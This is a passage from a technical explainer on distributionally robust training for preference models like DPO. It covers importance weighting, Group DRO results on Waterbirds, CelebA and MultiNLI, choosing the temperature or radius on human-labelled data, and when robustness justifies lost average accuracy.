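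With a squared loss, the result also holds approximately for very wide networks. For classification, linear models approach the same decision boundary under any weights that settle at positive values. An L2 penalty changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the model's fit to its training data. The proofs assume that training runs for as long as necessary, without early stopping.

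DPO-style training does not fit these assumptions well. Developers usually run it for only a few passes and stop while the loss is well above zero, and labels on similar pairs often contradict one another. Weights can matter substantially in a short run. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) finds that they affect how fast a linear model converges even when it can separate the data perfectly. Mandal and colleagues also keep the best reward model from the run instead of the last one, which could preserve an effect of weighting that further training would remove.

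KL-based DRO has an extra difficulty with DPO, because the weights on the pairs can be nearly equal. At the start every pair has a loss of log 2, so all the weights are the same. They spread out as the model learns some pairs faster than others, and they would become equal again if the model fitted every pair. At λ = 1, once every loss is below 0.1, the largest weight is at most about 11% above the smallest. A developer can check for this by recording the effective sample size of the weights in each batch. If it stays close to the batch size, the worst-case step is having very little effect.

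DoRA's ablation suggests that fixed weights still have some effect at normal training lengths, since the classifier weights alone raised LIRE's win rate by eight points on one task. The ablation did not vary training length. Running DPO with and without weights for one, three and thirty passes would directly test whether the effect fades with longer training.

Weights can also be unnecessary when the model can represent the true relation. For least-squares regression, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) show in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* that every strength of weighting then leads to the same answer with enough data, so full weighting tends only to add variance. If the model can't represent the true relation, the best strength depends on the size of the shift, the noise and the accuracy of the estimated ratios. They therefore average the predictions from several strengths instead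 of choosing one.

### Group DRO needed help from regularisation

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, ran into the fading problem with Group DRO and found a way round it. They used three datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, for example, most of the water birds appear against water. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another, which words like "never" tend to give away. Each group is one combination of label and feature. These are accuracies on test data:

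| Dataset and training length | Average: ordinary → Group DRO | Worst group: ordinary → Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, to convergence | 97.3% → 97.4% | 60.0% → 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 93.8% → 93.2% | 6.7% → 86.0% |
| CelebA, to convergence | 94.8% → 94.7% | 41.1% → 41.1% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 94.6% → 91.8% | 25.0% → 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, to convergence | 82.5% → 82.0% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
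| MultiNLI, stopped early | 82.8% → 81.4% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

At convergence, models trained with either method classified nearly every training example correctly, even in the rarest groups. Group DRO therefore had almost nothing left to improve in training, and it made little or no difference to test results on CelebA and MultiNLI. Early stopping kept the models from fitting all the training examples, so the choice of objective mattered again.

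Early stopping made the ordinary model much worse on the rare groups in the two image datasets, so Group DRO's advantage there looks larger in the table than it should. Compared with the better of the two ordinary models, Group DRO still gained 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

The same break-even calculation applies to MultiNLI, where early-stopped Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points and raised accuracy by at least 11.7 points on the group that the ordinary model handled worst. Suppose a share t of the target comes from that group and the rest has the training mix. Group DRO is sure to be more accurate on the target if 11.7t is more than 1.4(1 − t), which requires t to exceed about 11%. This is a much more favorable trade-off than in the two-region example.

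Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight is simpler, but on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8% accuracy on the worst group after tuning, slightly below ordinary training. When the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights reproduces the worst-case solution, as equal weights do in the two-region example. Sagawa and colleagues show with a counterexample that this can fail for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks.

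Preference training already meets one condition for this success, early stopping, but it rarely meets the other, a group label on every training example. Developers might be able to use answer length instead, putting the pairs where the longer answer won in one group and the rest in another, so that training can't neglect the cases where people wanted something short. But if the labels came from a judge that favors longer answers, many in the first group would be wrong, and Group DRO would treat them as correct.

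### Choosing the temperature or the radius

None of this theory gives developers a value for λ or ρ. They have to try several values and test the resulting models on data that resembles the target, with prompts like those users will send and labels from people.

They should set these pairs aside before training anything, including the classifier. They should include ordinary average-loss training among the several settings they try. They can then measure how much performance the other settings lose, compared with that baseline, on prompts like the training ones, and how much they gain on prompts from the shifts they worry about. The final estimate should come from a further portion of the pairs that wasn't used to choose the setting, because the best of eight settings will have scored highest partly by luck.

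The human-labelled set needs to be reasonably large. If two settings disagree on 10% of 1,000 pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point. When several settings look equally good, the mildest is a sensible choice because it probably reduces average performance the least if no shift occurs. Mean log loss on human labels is also worth comparing, because robust training can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy.

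Tuning on synthetic validation data defeats the purpose of robust training, because validation pairs from the training distribution measure the loss under P, which average-loss training already minimises. In the two-region example, θ = 0.2 will always score best on a validation set with the same 80–20 split. Calculating the worst-case error on that data doesn't help either, because with an f-divergence uncertainty set, the worst-case error ranks the models in the same order as the ordinary error.

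Biased labels can even reverse the comparison. In the earlier pizza example, where people preferred the short answer 70% of the time and the judge 40%, DPO learned 40% and KL-based DRO at λ = 1 learned 45%. Their log losses on that pair are:

| Validation labels | DPO | KL-based DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's | 0.673 | 0.678 |
| People's | 0.795 | 0.739 |

DPO does better than the robust version on the judge's labels, but worse by a wider margin on human labels. Neither model ranks the answers correctly, so a developer with these human labels should also consider using some of them for direct correction. Labels used for correction can't then be used to choose λ.

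A developer with no human labels could try importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007. It multiplies each validation loss by an estimated density ratio. But weights based only on prompts and responses do not correct the judge's bias.

### When the cost is worth paying

The likelihood of a shift matters as much as its size. In the two-region example, the loss is linear in s, so a developer who wants the lowest expected loss needs to know only the expected share. Suppose the second region's share will either rise to 60%, with probability p, or stay at 20%. Full worst-case training (θ = 0.5) then has a lower expected loss than average-loss training if p is above 37.5%, and the mild version (θ = 0.3) does if p is above 12.5%.

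Serious harm can justify the cost with no shift at all. Let each unit of loss in the second region do H times as much harm as in the first. On the unshifted mix, θ = 0.5 does less harm than θ = 0.2 if

```
0.8 · 0.25 + 0.2 · 0.25 H  <  0.8 · 0.04 + 0.2 · 0.64 H,      so H > 2.15
```

If the developer knows H, it is better to use H directly in the weights of an average loss. For H = 3, this gives θ = 0.43 and total harm of 0.343, compared with 0.350 at θ = 0.5 and 0.416 at θ = 0.2. Worst-case training makes more sense when some failures would clearly be serious but nobody knows how serious or how common they will be.

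A developer has little reason to give up several points of average quality for robustness if the chatbot mostly helps with brainstorming and its users are much like those who tested it. The developer has a much stronger reason if the chatbot will sometimes get questions about overdoses, provided the training data contain such questions with reliable labels. If many of the high-loss labels are mistakes, the developer should remove them first or use a method such as DORO. Otherwise, robust training will sacrifice average quality to fit those mistakes.

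Group labels also improve the trade-off between robustness and average performance, because they limit the worst case to plausible shifts. Worst-case training can't reverse a consistent bias in the judge, so a developer whose only concern is that bias would do better to spend the money on human labels.
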